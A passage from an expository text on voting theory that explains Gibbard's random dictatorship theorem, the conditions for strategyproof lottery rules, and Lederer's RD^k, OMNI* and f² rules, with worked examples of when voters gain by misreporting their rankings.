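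Whether a voter sees a gain in deserting a depends on how the theory treats ties. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* also describes ways of comparing tied outcomes without lotteries, in which an optimistic voter judges a tie by its best member and a pessimistic voter by its worst. An optimist would see no gain in deserting a, because the tie between b and c already contains b, but a pessimist would. If the rule breaks the tie with an even-chance draw, every voter who maximises expected utility gains by deserting a.

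The number of voters also matters. With three voters and three alternatives, the same plurality rule is U-strategyproof for all voters whose upper gap is at least as large as their lower gap. An alternative with two first places wins for certain, and a voter who put something else first cannot prevent it. Otherwise there is a three-way tie, and the voter faces the same choice as in Lederer's example. With five voters, there is a profile in which a voter's favourite has no chance of winning, so the voter loses nothing by abandoning it. Lederer's RD^k and OMNI*, two variants of RD that elect a near-unanimous favourite for certain, avoid this by giving alternative a some chance of winning at that profile.

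## Which rules are strategyproof for every utility function

RD gives no voter a reason to misreport, whatever their utility gaps are. In the 1977 paper, Gibbard completely described the rules with this property, which are called SD-strategyproof. Lederer notes that each of them either treats voters or alternatives unfairly or relies heavily on chance.

### Three procedures and a theorem

Gibbard starts with three procedures that are strategyproof for every utility function. The first is RD, which draws one ballot from a hat. The second, which we can call the *pair draw*, collects the ballots, then draws two alternatives from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. The third tosses a coin to choose between RD and the pair draw.

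The pair draw is strategyproof because a false ranking can only hurt the voter. It rarely changes the outcome, since the voter must have put two alternatives in the wrong order, that pair must be drawn, and the vote must be close enough for one ballot to decide it. When all three happen, the voter gets the alternative they like less.

The 101 Club shows how differently these procedures can behave. Suppose the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet. The chances are then:

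| Procedure | Football | Ballet | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Pair draw | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Coin toss between the two | 41.4% | 24.8% | 33.8% |

The pair draw gives the musical, the Condorcet winner, the highest chance of winning, and it never elects the alternative that loses both of its pairwise votes. But the musical's chance would still be only 2/3 if all 101 members put it first, because one of the three pairs doesn't include it. With ten alternatives, a unanimous favourite would win one time in five.

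A rule is *unilateral* if the lottery depends only on one fixed voter's ballot, and *duple* if only two fixed alternatives can win. By Gibbard's theorem, every SD-strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. RD mixes n unilateral rules, one for each voter, and the pair draw mixes one duple rule for each pair of alternatives.

A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. Zeckhauser had described a version of RD in which each voter puts several tickets in the hat, say three for their first choice, two for their second and one for their third. Each voter's tickets form a unilateral rule that sometimes elects the voter's second or third choice. Voters still do best by ranking honestly, since putting two alternatives in the wrong order gives the better one fewer tickets. Zeckhauser concluded that only variants of RD reward honest rankings, and Gibbard pointed to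 the pair draw as a counterexample.

### The two conditions behind the theorem

Some unilateral rules do reward lying, such as one that always elects a certain voter's last choice. Gibbard therefore adds two conditions, which together are equivalent to SD-strategyproofness:

- A rule is *localized* if, whenever a voter reorders a ballot without changing which alternatives fill the top j places, the total probability of those j alternatives stays the same.
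- A rule is *nonperverse* if moving an alternative up one place on a ballot never lowers its probability.

The first condition follows from the inequalities P_j ≥ Q_j of the previous section. If two rankings have the same top j alternatives and one is the voter's true ranking, reporting the other cannot raise the total probability of those alternatives. This holds whichever of the two is the true ranking, so both reports must give the same total.

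It follows that when a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives on a ballot, the probabilities of the other alternatives don't change. Any probability that shifts must go from the alternative that moved down to the one that moved up, or else the voter would gain by reporting the wrong order. Lederer's three-voter example breaks the first condition, because the probability of c falls from 1/3 to zero when voter 1 swaps a and b.

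Conversely, if a rule meets both conditions, no misreport can benefit a voter. A voter can turn the true ranking into any false one by a series of swaps, first lifting the false favourite to the top, then the next alternative to second place, and so on. To get from a, b, c to c, b, a, for example, c passes b, then c passes a, and finally b passes a. Every swap lifts an alternative past one that the voter truly prefers to it. Under the two conditions, each swap can therefore only move probability from a better alternative to a worse one, so the voter never gains, whatever the utility gaps between alternatives.

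### How Gibbard takes a rule apart

The harder half of the proof splits an arbitrary SD-strategyproof rule into unilateral and duple parts. When a voter who ranks x just above y swaps them, Gibbard measures how much probability moves from x to y, and asks which of the other voters' opinions can change that amount.

Other voters can change the effect of the first voter's swap of x and y only through how they rank x against y. Suppose a second voter swaps two neighbours w and z that are not the same pair as x and y. At least one of x and y is not involved in this swap, so its probability stays the same, whether or not the first voter has already swapped x and y. The first voter's swap therefore changes that alternative's probability by the same amount as before. Since y gains whatever x loses, the whole effect is unchanged.

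Gibbard then shows that the effect is the sum of two numbers. One depends only on how all the voters rank x against y, as in a vote between two alternatives. The other depends only on the swapping voter's own ballot.

To separate the unilateral part from the duples, Gibbard measures how much probability an alternative loses when a given voter moves it to last place, and takes the smallest loss over all possible ballots of the other voters. This is the probability that the voter gives the alternative however the others vote. These amounts, taken over all alternatives, make up the voter's unilateral part. Gibbard also sets aside any probability that an alternative keeps even when everybody ranks it last. The remaining probability depends only on pairwise comparisons and splits into duples.

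The coin toss between RD and the pair draw is a good test of this method. With three voters and three alternatives, a voter who moves their favourite to last place lowers its probability of winning by 1/6 through the RD half. If the other two voters agree about every pair, the voter cannot change any majority, so the probability falls no further. Each voter's unilateral part is therefore a dictatorship with weight 1/6. Subtracting all three leaves a total weight of 1/2, made up of three majority votes with weight 1/6 each.

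### What fairness leaves

Salvador Barberà described the fair rules on this list in *Majority and Positional Voting in a Probabilistic Framework* (1979). An anonymous and neutral rule is SD-strategyproof exactly if it is a mixture of a *point voting* rule and a *supporting size* rule. In a point voting rule, each voter gives an alternative a fixed amount of probability that depends on its place on the ballot, and higher places never earn less. RD is the extreme case, in which first place earns 1/n and every other place earns nothing. In a supporting size rule, the probability of x is

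f(x) = Σ b(number of voters who prefer x to y),

where the sum runs over all other alternatives y. The function b never falls as support grows, and b(i) + b(n − i) = 2/(m(m − 1)), so that each pair of alternatives shares out the same amount. The pair draw gives the whole amount to the majority's choice.

Some rules are both mixtures of duples and mixtures of unilateral rules, so Gibbard's decomposition is not always unique. One such rule picks two alternatives at random and uses one randomly picked ballot to decide between them. An alternative's chance of winning is then proportional to its Borda score, which is the number of alternatives each voter ranks below it, summed over all voters.

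### Unanimity removes the duples

Almost any requirement of decisiveness sharply shortens the list. For example, when there are at least three alternatives, unanimity rules out every SD-strategyproof mixture that gives positive weight to a duple. If the duple is for x and y and every voter ranks a third alternative z first, the duple still elects x or y, so the mixture elects z with probability below 1.

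The unilateral parts must be dictatorships for a similar reason. If every voter ranks voter k's favourite first, unanimity requires that alternative to win with certainty, so each part of the mixture must elect it with certainty. Voter k's part depends only on k's ballot, so it elects k's favourite however the others vote. The result is a *random dictatorship*, which draws voter i with some fixed probability αᵢ and elects that voter's favourite.

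Anonymity then makes the probabilities equal. If voter 1 alone puts a first, a wins with probability α₁. If voters 1 and 2 trade ballots, a wins with probability α₂, so anonymity requires α₁ = α₂. RD is therefore the only rule that is SD-strategyproof, anonymous and unanimous when there are three or more alternatives. With two alternatives, majority rule is a duple and also satisfies all three conditions.

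Gibbard stated this result for ex post efficiency instead of unanimity and credited it to Hugo Sonnenschein. Researchers now usually call it Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem. Because RD is ex post efficient, unanimity and ex post efficiency are equivalent for SD-strategyproof rules with at least three alternatives. *An alternative direct proof of Gibbard’s random dictatorship theorem* (Tanaka 2003) gives a simpler proof that does not first describe all the SD-strategyproof rules.

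Gibbard considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways to make a community's decisions. That seems too harsh on RD, which gives every voter the same influence, but it is easy to see the objection to a method that can let one voter in a million decide. By the theorem, an anonymous rule that is certain to elect a near-unanimous favourite must let some voters gain by misreporting.

### Efficiency before the draw

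Gibbard also considered *ex ante efficiency*, which is stronger than ex post efficiency. It requires that, before the draw, no other lottery would give every voter a higher expected utility, whatever utility functions fit the ballots. With at least three alternatives, dictatorships are the only SD-strategyproof rules that satisfy it.

Like Zeckhauser's two-voter example, the proof relies on a compromise that everyone prefers to the draw. Suppose three voters use RD. Voter 1 has utilities 1, 0.4 and 0 for x, y and z, while voters 2 and 3 both have utilities 0, 0.7 and 1. RD elects x with probability 1/3 and z with probability 2/3, so the expected utility is 1/3 for voter 1 and 2/3 for each of the others. Electing y for certain would give them 0.4 and 0.7 instead. Gibbard's general argument constructs such a compromise for every random dictatorship in which more than one voter could be drawn.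 If voter k is drawn with probability α, one can choose utilities so that k values y slightly above α and the others value it slightly above 1 − α.

This test is hard for a rule that uses only rankings, because the same ballots could come from voters who find y nearly worthless, and electing y would then make all of them worse off. Only a lottery that gives some voter their favourite for certain can be right for both electorates.

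Gibbard's theorem also gives a new proof of the 1973 result on rules without chance. For each set of ballots, such a rule elects one alternative with probability 1, so every part of the mixture must elect that same alternative. The rule is therefore identical to each of its parts, so it must itself be unilateral or duple.

### Ties and missing rankings

The theorem depends on ballots without ties. Gibbard's counterexample is a *serial dictatorship*, in which the dictator's favourite wins. If the dictator ranks several alternatives equal first, a "prime henchman" chooses among them, and a fixed list settles any remaining ties. Nobody can gain by misreporting, but the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. The mixture could not include a duple rule, because neither alternative in a given pair can win if the dictator puts neither first. Any unilateral rule in it would have to belong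 to the dictator, so the mixture would ignore the henchman's ballot, which sometimes affects the outcome.

Allowing ties does little to loosen this restriction, however. Gibbard notes that such a rule must still coincide with one of the mixtures at profiles where nobody reports a tie. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, showed that no extension of RD to ballots with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

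Excluding some rankings or profiles can make more difference. In *Random dictatorship domains*, Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2014) constructed sets of rankings that force dictatorship on deterministic rules but do not force random dictatorship on randomised ones. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* instead admits only profiles that have a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, a rule that can elect each alternative for certain is then strategyproof only if it randomises over dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. Electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof here because a voter who prefers y to the Condorcet winner x already ranks y above x, so misreporting cannot help y beat x. If enough other profiles are added and the collection stays sufficiently connected, random dictatorships are again the only such rules that are strategyproof.

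### How few utility functions does the theorem need?

All the results so far require a rule to be strategyproof for every utility function. Brandl and colleagues' objection to contrived utility functions would be much weaker if the random dictatorship theorem required strategyproofness for only a few plausible ones.

As the previous section showed, if honesty is best for a voter with one overwhelming utility gap, after the j-th choice, however small the other gaps are, then P_j ≥ Q_j. Full SD-strategyproofness therefore amounts to making honesty best for m − 1 types of voter, one for each position of the overwhelming gap. A voter with an overwhelming first gap cares almost only about their favourite. One with an overwhelming second gap is happy with either of their top two and dislikes everything else. With two voters, these two types are enough to prove the random dictatorship theorem.

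Suppose a unanimous rule protects both types, and voter 1 puts a first while voter 2 puts b first.

1. Let voter 1 rank b second. By putting b first, voter 1 could make b win for certain, so an honest ballot must also give a and b a combined probability of 1. Otherwise the misreport would benefit a voter with an overwhelming second gap. The same holds if voter 2 ranks a second.
2. If a voter rearranges their ballot below first place, the probability of their favourite stays the same, because of the voters with an overwhelming first gap. Together with step 1, this means that a wins with some fixed probability α and b with 1 − α, however the two voters rank the rest.
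3. Now let voter 2 rank b first and c second, and then swap them. The combined probability of b and c must stay the same, because of the voters with an overwhelming second gap. So c now wins with probability 1 − α, and a keeps α.
4. The same argument applies to voter 1. Changing one favourite at a time leads from any pair of different favourites to any other, so α is the same for all of them. The rule draws voter 1 with probability α and voter 2 otherwise.

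Step 4 needs a third alternative because the two favourites cannot go from a and b to b and a, changing one at a time, without either coinciding or passing through a third alternative. The proof also uses few rankings, since it only requires that any two alternatives can fill the top two places in either order. With ten alternatives, 90 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings can be enough.

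### Sen's theorem and Lederer's remark

Arunava Sen (2011) proved a theorem of this kind for any number of voters. Sen's condition, *limited-comparison strategyproofness*, requires honesty to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of utility functions. According to Lederer, the class contains three types, with an arbitrarily large gap after the first, second or third choice. Only P₁, P₂ and P₃ in the gap formula matter, so the condition allows a misreport to improve a voter's chance of getting one of their top four or top five choices.

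Sen's proof also works for any set of admissible rankings with a *free triple at the top*, meaning that any three alternatives can fill the top three places in any order. With three or more voters and at least three alternatives, every unanimous rule that satisfies limited-comparison strategyproofness on such a set is a random dictatorship. With two voters, weaker assumptions about both the rankings and the utility functions are enough.

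The proof is by induction on the number of voters. The usual method is to merge two voters into one by making them cast identical ballots. The merged rule is still unanimous, and it is still strategyproof because voters with the same true ranking cannot gain by misreporting together. If the theorem holds for n − 1 voters, the merged rule is a random dictatorship. The remaining step is to show how the merged voter's probability divides between the two voters when they disagree.

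Lederer also remarks that, with at least three voters and three alternatives, the types with an overwhelming first or second gap are enough without the third. According to the remark, this can be shown with the ideas behind another of Lederer's theorems, on voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites, but it gives no written proof.

How much these results add depends on the number of alternatives. With three alternatives there are two gaps, so strategyproofness for Lederer's two types is the same as SD-strategyproofness, and the remark is equivalent to Gibbard's theorem. With four, Lederer's two types leave out one gap, but Sen's three types cover them all, so Sen's restriction on utility functions matters only with five or more. With twelve, Lederer's version drops nine of the eleven inequalities, including the one for voters who mainly want to stop one candidate from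 winning.

The remaining types are plausible, since many voters have one favourite and care little about the rest, and many would accept either of two similar candidates but strongly oppose the others. The size of the gaps is harder to defend, because both results require protection for voters with one gap that is arbitrarily large compared with their other gaps. No finite list of utility functions can replace this condition.

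A simple mixture shows why. Take three or more voters. With probability λ, use RD. Otherwise, elect any alternative that at least n − 1 voters put first, and use RD only if there is none. The one dangerous case is that n − 2 voters put x first, another voter puts something else first, and the last voter can complete the near-unanimous group by deserting their own favourite for x. This misreport moves probability 1/n from the voter's favourite to x, and (1 − λ)/n from the other dissenter's favourite to x. It cannot pay if

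u(1) − u(2) ≥ (1 − λ) × (u(2) − u(m)).

Every utility function in any given finite list satisfies this inequality once λ is close enough to 1. The mixture is then safe for the whole list and, like RD, ex post efficient. But it is not a random dictatorship, since a near-unanimous favourite wins with a higher probability than its share of first places. At λ = 0.99, the rule is safe for everyone whose first gap is at least a hundredth of the distance from their second choice to their last, but it barely differs from RD. For example, the favourite of nine out of ten voters wins with probability 0.901 instead of 0.9.

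### When the rule elects a set

Many procedures end with a shortlist instead of a winner. In *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026), a rule assigns probabilities to sets of alternatives, and a later stage picks the final winner from the set drawn. Each voter has a utility function and a belief about how likely each alternative is to survive that later stage. Suppose a voter gives a and b belief weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and utilities of 1 and 2. The set {a, b} is then worth (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2)/0.8 = 11/8 to that voter.

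If voters may hold any such beliefs and there are three or more alternatives, every unanimous and strategyproof rule is a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and elects the set containing only that voter's favourite. More rules are possible if all voters expect each member of a set to have an equal chance. A rule may then draw a pair of voters and elect the set of their two favourites, which is called a *random bi-dictatorship*. With two or three voters, or with at least four alternatives, there are no other possibilities. With exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, there is a larger family of rules, in which the probability of an outcome depends on which group of voters ranks an alternative first.

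If the later stage gives each member of the set an equal chance, the extra freedom affects only the shortlist. Drawing two voters and then tossing a coin between their favourites is equivalent to drawing one voter, and the same holds for the larger family. Under all these rules, the outcome depends only on the voters' favourites, and voting honestly maximises a voter's expected utility from the final winner for every utility function. Gibbard's theorem therefore applies to the two stages taken together, and the final winner again comes from a random dictatorship.

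## Electing a near-unanimous favourite for certain

RD is not k-unanimous for any k above zero, and Jean-Pierre Benoît proved in 2002 that the same is true of every SD-strategyproof rule for three or more alternatives. Lederer constructs two variants of RD that always elect a near-unanimous favourite, and works out exactly which voters can gain by misreporting under each. Voters who like their favourite much more than their second choice cannot gain under either variant.

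### RD^k: certainty after a landslide

The rule RD^k has two steps:

1. If at least n − k voters rank the same alternative first, elect it.
2. Otherwise, act as RD.

Here k is at least 1 and, as k-unanimity requires, less than n/2. The simple mixture in the previous section combined RD with RD^1.

A voter can gain by misreporting only if the false ballot makes an alternative pass the test in step 1 when it would otherwise fail. If some alternative already passes, the voters who rank it first have their best outcome, and the others cannot take first places away from it. If no alternative passes whichever ballot the voter casts, the rule acts as RD, under which a misreport never helps. In the remaining case, exactly n − k − 1 other voters rank some alternative x first, the voter's own favourite is a different alternative y, and the remaining k voters have favourites other than x.

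Each ballot contributes 1/n to the honest lottery. If the voter deserts y for x, then x wins for certain. It takes 1/n from y and another 1/n from the favourite of each of the k remaining voters. The transfer from y costs the voter (u(y) − u(x))/n, and each of the k other transfers brings in at most (u(x) − u(m))/n. The misreport is most attractive when x is the voter's second choice and all k remaining voters rank the voter's last choice first. Honesty is therefore best at every profile exactly when

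u(1) − u(2) ≥ k × (u(2) − u(m)).

The number of voters drops out because all the transfers have the same size.

Take RD^1 with five voters and three alternatives, so that four first places win for certain. Three voters rank b first and one ranks c first. The fifth voter truly ranks a above b above c. An honest ballot gives b probability 3/5 and a and c 1/5 each, while putting b first makes b win for certain. By the gap formula, the difference is

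u(p) − u(q) = 1/5 × (u(1) − u(2)) − 1/5 × (u(2) − u(3)),

so the upper gap must be at least as large as the lower one. With utilities 3, 1 and 0, the honest lottery is worth 6/5 and b is worth 1. With utilities 3, 2 and 0, the honest lottery is worth only 9/5 and b is worth 2, so the misreport pays.

Under RD^2, three first places out of five are enough to elect an alternative for certain. In the critical profile, two other voters rank b first and two rank c first, so an honest ballot gives a, b and c probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. By switching from a to b, the voter avoids a 2/5 chance of c, compared with 1/5 when four first places are required. Honesty is therefore optimal only if the utility gap between a and b is at least twice the gap between b and c. A voter with utilities 3, 1 and 0 is exactly at this threshold.

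If we rescale utilities so that the best alternative is worth 1 and the worst 0, the condition requires the second choice to be worth at most 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for RD^1 and 1/3 for RD^2. If a hundred voters want an alternative that 90 of them rank first to win for certain, k is 10 and the limit is 1/11. Most voters would probably value their second choice above that. But the misreport helps only if exactly 89 of the other 99 voters rank the same alternative first, and a voter would rarely know this.

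### OMNI*: an even draw unless there is a majority

Lederer's other rule has no parameter:

1. If more than half the voters rank the same alternative first, elect it.
2. Otherwise, list every alternative that at least one voter ranks first, and draw one from the list, all equally likely.

OMNI* is named after the *omninomination rule*, which uses only step 2. Brandt and Lederer (2024) study both rules in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*. OMNI* is k-unanimous for every k below n/2.

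A voter can gain under OMNI* either by completing a majority for some alternative y, so that y is elected without a draw, or by adding y to the list while another ballot keeps the voter's favourite on it. In both cases, the misreport benefits the voter exactly when they value y more than the average of the alternatives on the honest list, since adding y to the list raises that average only if y is worth more than it. Any other misreport that changes the lottery removes the voter's favourite from the list and passes its probability to alternatives the voter likes less.

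The voter has most to gain when y is the second choice and the honest list consists of the favourite and everything from third place down. Honesty is then best exactly when

u(1) − u(2) ≥ Σ (u(2) − u(j)),

where j runs from 3 to m. Moving all the terms to one side gives u(1) + … + u(m) ≥ m × u(2). In other words, the second choice must be worth no more than an even draw among all the alternatives.

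Suppose there are five alternatives, a to e, and five voters. One voter has utilities 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for them, and the other four voters rank a, c, d and e first, respectively. If the first voter is honest, the list is a, c, d, e and the draw gives that voter an expected utility of 8/4 = 2. If the voter puts b first instead, all five alternatives are on the list, because another voter still ranks a first, and the expected utility rises to 11/5 = 2.2. Under RD the same misreport would move a fifth of the probability from a to b, which would lower the voter's expected utility.

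To misreport in this way, a voter only needs to know which alternatives are already on the list and that no alternative has a majority. The misreport matters mainly in small groups with many alternatives. In a large electorate with few candidates, every candidate is usually somebody's favourite, so the list is already full.

With fewer voters than alternatives, the list is never long enough for the whole condition to be necessary. With three voters, OMNI* and RD^1 are the same rule. If at least two voters agree, their favourite wins, and if all three disagree, each favourite gets probability 1/3. With three voters and four alternatives, the rule is therefore safe whenever u(1) − u(2) ≥ u(2) − u(4), which is the condition for RD^1 and is weaker than the sum above.

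### Choosing between the two rules

The sum in the condition for OMNI* has m − 2 terms, none larger than u(2) − u(m), so when k is at least m − 2, OMNI* is safe for every voter for whom RD^k is safe. It also needs only a bare majority to elect an alternative for certain. With a hundred voters and three alternatives, RD^10 requires the gap between a voter's first and second choices to be at least ten times the gap between the second and third, whereas OMNI* only requires the first gap to be at least as large as the second. RD^k is safer when k is small and there are many alternatives. For example, if there are ten alternatives and a voter finds everything below second place about equally bad, RD^1 requires the first gap to be about as large as the second, while OMNI* requires it to be about eight times as large.

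OMNI* achieves this by ignoring how many first places each alternative has unless one has a majority. In the 101 Club, where no alternative has a majority, the musical wins with probability 1/3, the same as football and ballet, instead of 1/101 as under RD. A few voters who rank frivolous alternatives first can therefore reduce the serious contenders' chances. With ten alternatives on the list, one that half the voters rank first wins with probability 1/10.

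Brandt and Lederer give a reason to single out OMNI*. It randomises least among the anonymous and neutral rules that depend only on voters' first choices, always draw evenly from some set of alternatives, and allow no misreport that benefits the voter under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Like RD and RD^k, it is also ex post efficient.

Lederer concedes that both rules feel "somewhat ad hoc", since they only adjust RD. But Lederer's next theorem shows that no rule in a large class can elect near-unanimous favourites and be strategyproof for many more voters than these two are.

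### The limit for rank-based rules

We can summarise a profile in a table of how many voters rank each alternative first, second, and so on. A rule is *rank-based* if the lottery depends only on this table. RD, RD^k and OMNI* are rank-based, since they use only first-place counts. So are rules that award points for each place on a ballot, such as those using Borda scores. The pair draw is not rank-based, because the table does not always show which of two alternatives a majority prefers.

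Lederer's theorem concerns k-unanimity for any k from 1 up to the largest whole number below n/2, with at least three voters and three alternatives. No rank-based rule can meet this requirement and be strategyproof for a utility function and its renamings if

u(1) − u(2) < Σ (u(2) − u(j)),

where j runs over the k lowest places but never above third place. For k = 1 the sum is just u(2) − u(m), which is the threshold for RD^1. Once k reaches m − 2, it runs over every place from third down and gives the threshold for OMNI*. In both cases, no rank-based rule can be safe for a voter below the threshold.

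The proof is easiest to follow with four voters, three alternatives and k = 1, so that three first places win for certain. Suppose a rank-based rule meets this requirement and is safe for voters whose upper gap is smaller than their lower gap. Compare its lotteries at two profiles:

| Voter | Profile R | Profile S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, c, b | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, b, a | b, c, a |
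| 4 | a, b, c | a, b, c |

In both profiles, a comes first twice, second once and last once; b comes first once, second twice and last once; and c comes first once, second once and last twice. So the rule must produce the same lottery p at both.

At R, voter 1 could put a first, which would give a three first places and certain victory. Since a is voter 1's second choice, honesty is best only if

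p(b) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ p(c) × (u(2) − u(3)).

At S, voter 2 could also make a win for certain. Voter 2's favourite is c and last choice is b, so here the condition is

p(c) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ p(b) × (u(2) − u(3)).

Adding the two gives

(p(b) + p(c)) × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ (p(b) + p(c)) × (u(2) − u(3)).

The upper gap is smaller than the lower one, so this can hold only if p(b) and p(c) are both zero. The rule must elect a for certain at both profiles, although only two of the four voters rank it first.

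The same argument applies with voter 2's ballot fixed at c, a, b and voter 4 in voter 2's earlier role. Voters who rank a first or last can reorder the other two alternatives without affecting a's victory, since otherwise one of them would gain by a misreport. Two first places are now enough for a to win, and by the same inequalities, one is enough too. So a wins for certain when only voter 1 ranks it first, voters 2 and 4 rank c above a above b, and voter 3 ranks b above c above a. But if voter 3 puts c first, c has three first places and must win. Voter 3 prefers c to a, so the rule rewards this misreport.

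For larger k, Lederer compares k + 1 profiles with the same table and adds up k + 1 inequalities. With k = 2 and five alternatives, the voters who could make a win for certain have these rankings, one in each profile:

- b, a, e, c, d
- c, a, e, d, b
- d, a, e, b, c

Each of b, c and d appears once in first place, once in fourth and once in last. Adding the inequalities therefore multiplies their probabilities by u(1) − u(2) on one side and by (u(2) − u(4)) + (u(2) − u(5)) on the other. If the first factor is smaller, b, c and d must all have probability zero. Any probability on e would make the inequality harder to satisfy, so a again wins for certain. Repeating the step reduces the number of voters who rank a first until only k remain, and k-unanimity then requires another alternative to win.

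### Thresholds with five alternatives

Lederer illustrates the results with five alternatives and at least eleven voters. The utilities of the second to fifth choices are fixed at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and only u(1), the utility of the first choice, varies. RD^1 requires u(1) − 3 ≥ 3, so u(1) must be at least 6. RD^2 requires u(1) − 3 ≥ 2 × 3 and OMNI* requires u(1) − 3 ≥ 1 + 2 + 3, so u(1) must be at least 9 for both.

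| k | No rank-based rule works if u(1) is below | RD^k works from | OMNI* works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 9 |

These requirements are strict. Voters with evenly spaced utilities have u(1) = 4, so no rank-based rule can both be safe for them and elect an alternative for certain when only one voter dissents. The same is true for any number of alternatives above three, because second and last place are then more than one step apart.

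The table leaves a gap at k = 2, where the theorem excludes values below 8 but both rules need 9. Lederer closes it with a rule for five voters that acts as RD if they have at least four different favourites and as OMNI* otherwise.

To see why this helps, take a voter with u(1) = 8, for whom neither RD^2 nor OMNI* is safe:

- RD^2 fails when two voters rank this voter's second choice first and two rank the last choice first. The honest lottery is worth 8/5 + 6/5 = 2.8, and completing a majority for the second choice is worth 3. There are only three different favourites here, so the combined rule draws evenly among them, which is worth 11/3.
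- OMNI* fails when the other four voters rank the first, third, fourth and fifth choices first. Adding the second choice to the list raises the value of the draw from 2.75 to 2.8. With four favourites, the combined rule acts as RD, so the honest lottery is worth 3.8 and the misreport 2.8.

The tightest case for the combined rule is when two voters rank the second choice first and the other two rank the fourth and fifth choices first. An honest ballot then gives an expected utility of 8/5 + 6/5 + 1/5 = 3, the same as electing the second choice for certain. In general, the rule is safe if u(1) − u(2) is at least (u(2) − u(m−1)) + (u(2) − u(m)), which matches the theorem's bound.

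To use the rule with more than five voters, one can draw five at random and apply it to their ballots. If all but two voters rank an alternative first, at least three of any five do, so it still wins for certain. Each voter drawn faces the same choice as before, and the others have no influence. The same construction extends any k-unanimous rule to a larger electorate without weakening its protection, but k does not grow with the electorate. With a thousand voters, this rule guarantees victory only to an alternative that at least 998 of them rank first.

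For rank-based rules, the exact threshold therefore remains unknown only when there are at least six alternatives and k is between 3 and m − 3. Even then, the bound cannot rise by any fixed amount for all utility functions, because if a voter finds everything below second place almost equally bad, the k terms in the theorem's sum are almost equal and the sum is close to the threshold for RD^k. The open cases matter mainly to small groups with long lists of options, because a large electorate that allows for a few percent of dissenters usually has k well above m − 2, where OMNI* already reaches the limit.

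### Electing a shared second choice

A group might prefer to elect a compromise that everyone likes. Lederer considers *top-2 unanimity*, which requires a rule to elect an alternative for certain if every voter ranks it first or second and no other alternative has more than n/(m − 1) first places, rounded up. The condition makes sense only with four or more alternatives.

A rank-based rule that elects a near-unanimous favourite for certain needs the opposite condition on voters' utilities from OMNI*. With at least m(m − 2) voters, such a rule cannot be strategyproof for a utility function and its renamings if u(1) − u(2) is greater than the sum of u(2) − u(j) from third place down. OMNI* is strategyproof only for these utility functions and those where the two quantities are equal. Voters in the first group would prefer an even draw among all the alternatives to their second choice for certain,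 so a guaranteed compromise suits them badly.

No rank-based rule that satisfies both top-2 unanimity and ex post efficiency is strategyproof for even one utility function and its renamings. Lederer shows that a strategyproof rule of this kind would have to elect near-unanimous favourites for certain. By the theorem on rank-based rules, this requires a large gap in utility between a voter's first and second choices, which top-2 unanimity rules out. A refinement of the argument covers gaps exactly at the threshold.

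### A rule that is not rank-based

Some rules that are not rank-based can do better. With the help of a computer, Lederer found one for three alternatives and four voters, which we can call f². It works as follows:

- If three or four voters rank the same alternative first, it wins for certain.
- If two alternatives have two first places each, each wins with probability 1/2.
- If a has two first places and b and c have one each, the lottery depends on where the voters for b and c rank a:

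| The voters for b and c rank a | Probability of a | Probabilities of b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Both second | 1 | 0 each |
| Both last | 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| One second, one last | 4/7 | 2/7 for the one that both of these voters prefer to a, 1/7 for the other |

The same lotteries apply, with the names changed, when b or c has the two first places. Lederer reports that f² is strategyproof for every utility function with

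2 × (u(2) − u(3)) ≥ u(1) − u(2) ≥ ½ × (u(2) − u(3)).

A full check would involve 25,920 inequalities, but the two profiles from the proof are enough to show how f² gets below the limit for rank-based rules. At R, voter 1 ranks b above a above c, and voter 3 ranks c above b above a. Both prefer b to a, so the lottery is 4/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 1/7 for c. If voter 1 puts a first, a wins for certain. Honesty is best when

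2/7 × (u(1) − u(2)) ≥ 1/7 × (u(2) − u(3)),

which is exactly the lower limit of the range. A voter with utilities 3, 2 and 0 has nothing to gain, since the honest lottery is worth 6/7 + 8/7 = 2, the same as a for certain.

At S, voter 2 could make a the winner, and the probabilities of b and c are swapped. In each profile, the voter who could make a the winner is twice as likely to get their favourite as their last choice. A rank-based rule cannot do this, because R and S have the same table. If, to protect voter 1, it makes b more likely than c at R, it must do the same at S, which leaves voter 2 less protected there.

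The upper limit exists because f² also depends on the order below first place. Suppose two of four voters rank a first, and the other two rank b, c, a and c, b, a. If the voter who ranks b first votes honestly, b wins with probability 1/4 and a, that voter's last choice, wins with probability 1/2. If the voter instead moves a up to second place, these probabilities rise to 2/7 and 4/7. The increases are 1/28 for b and 1/14 for a, so the misreport raises the voter's expected utility if the utility gap between b and c is more than twice the gap between c and a. For example, with utilities of 4 for b, 1 for c and 0 for a, expected utility rises from 5/4 to 9/7.

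f² therefore protects a different group of voters from RD^1, which is safe for every voter whose upper gap is at least as large as the lower one. A planner who expects voters to have one strong favourite should prefer RD^1, and one who expects them to like their top two almost equally might do better with f², as long as the upper gap is at least half the lower one. The fractions in f² have no obvious meaning, though, and voters might find them hard to accept. Lederer could use the same computer method for more voters and alternatives, but sees little value in technical rules without a clear general form.

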